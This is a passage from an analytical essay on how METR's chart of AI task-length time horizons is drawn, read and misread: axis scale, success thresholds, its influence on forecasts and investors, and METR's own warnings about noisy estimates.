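| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 30 mm | 97 mm |
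| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 120 mm | 120 mm |

On the linear axis, the first three models are almost at the bottom, and three quarters of the rise comes in the last six months. A British entrepreneur described this pattern to Sky News as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". Steady exponential growth always looks like this on a linear axis, because the last doubling makes up half the height wherever the chart ends. A reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude that AI took off in late 2025.

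The logarithmic axis makes it easier to see whether growth has sped up, because the line bends upward when the doubling time shortens, and foxphilip uses it to point out the faster trend since 2024. The drawback is that the step from 3 hours to 12 takes up less space than the step from 30 seconds to 4 minutes.

The choice of axis also affects how uncertain the estimates look. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would run from 107 to 148 mm on the logarithmic axis. On the linear axis it would run from 53 to 660 mm, more than five times the height of the chart, so anyone drawing it would have to shrink everything else or cut the interval off.

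Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the whole line. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% ones. Dividing every value by five would move the line on this logarithmic chart down by 27 mm without changing its slope. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% time horizon was a little over an hour. Its point on the linear chart would drop from 120 mm to just over 10 mm.

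The success rate a chart uses can also change how big an advance looks. In figures that tdo posted in August 2025, GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 50% longer than that of OpenAI's earlier model o3, but its 80% time horizon was only 25% longer. foxphilip adds that the speed-up since 2024 is less clear at the 80% success rate.

### Do charts change beliefs?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether charts of AI progress change people's beliefs. The closest study is a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading, and the reading did not significantly change their ratings. But they had at least a year's experience or a master's-level understanding of machine learning, and they read arguments instead of looking at a chart. People who know less about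 AI may be easier to persuade.

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart has convinced many people that AI is advancing exponentially, and presumably that investing in it will pay off. They don't test whether the chart changed people's minds, and its popularity isn't enough to show that it did, because people also share charts that confirm what they already think. The Star describes AI sceptics sharing, as proof of hype, METR's finding that early AI tools slowed developers down.

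The evidence that METR's chart influenced investors is especially weak. OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate investment two months before METR published the chart. The chart may have influenced later investments, but The Star names no investor or executive who made a decision because of it. Sky News wrote that markets were moving in response to small changes in AI assessments, but it did not link any price change to METR.

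Researchers could test whether a trend chart affects investors' beliefs by checking whether share prices move in the hours after it is updated. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after Anthropic released the model, which would help separate reactions to the update from reactions to the release. To test the effect on the general public, researchers could show one group the chart, give another the same numbers in words and give a third neither, then ask all three about AI again a few weeks later.

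The evidence about individuals is better, and some have explained how the chart affected their views. Cotra raised her forecast after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the version 1.1 data, cites tenfold yearly growth in time horizons as a sign that human-level AI could be about three years away.

The chart has also made people expect slower progress. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. A commenter under tdo's post called GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, in which the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about the date, since the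 best model's 80% time horizon was still little more than an hour in February 2026.

People who study the same chart closely can also reach very different conclusions. In April, The Star's reporter asked METR's researchers for the probability that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Joel Becker of METR told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension once he understood the trend in AI.

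### METR's corrections

In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that many people overstated the precision of time horizons and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. The author cited the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 and admitted having "no idea" whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author also argued that there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, the kind of contest between AI companies that The Star describes.

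In February, METR launched a web page that shows the current chart at both success rates and lists changes to it. METR also answers common questions there, correcting several of the misreadings above.

METR staff repeated the warnings in public. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote on social media. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Lee found the model's interval by hovering over its dot on METR's page, but people who see only a screenshot of the chart can't do this.

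METR's staff were also trying to alert people. After the February result, one researcher posted on social media that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic", and Becker told Sky News that progress was accelerating. These statements are consistent with their warnings about noise, since a trend across many models can be clear even when the newest estimate isn't, but the two messages together are harder to convey in a headline.

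The November update addressed the chart's narrowness by adding tasks that call for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the change but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed. This time the limitation appeared in some headlines, including those of Newsroom America and Faisal (2026). However, the headline and opening of Faisal's article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, still omit the success rate and state simply that AI can finish a week's work.

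### Did the chart deserve the attention?

The trend was real, and people who ignored it missed something important. The paper's original extrapolation was that models would reach month-long tasks in 2030. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a working month about seven months after Astra, in spring 2027. Anyone who took the original trend line at face value in 2025 therefore expected too little progress on such tasks. In April, Lee couldn't tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, but the November data suggest it was real.

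But people also used the chart to settle questions it couldn't answer. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 the best models had time horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. People drew conclusions from these results about timelines, competition between the United States and China, and the quality of individual models. METR fits its curve to all of its tasks, so the estimates didn't rest only on those 14, but small differences between models were still weak evidence for such claims. Witkin thinks the chart's success shows how easily flawed research can persuade even experts when it makes a popular story look rigorous. That may explain some of the sharing, although later data support the trend.

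Relying on one chart also leaves people uninformed when it stops being updated. foxphilip warned that METR would soon be unable to measure the best models, and METR added no new time horizons between May and November 2026. An official who followed only METR's chart would have seen no progress in those months, although the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising.
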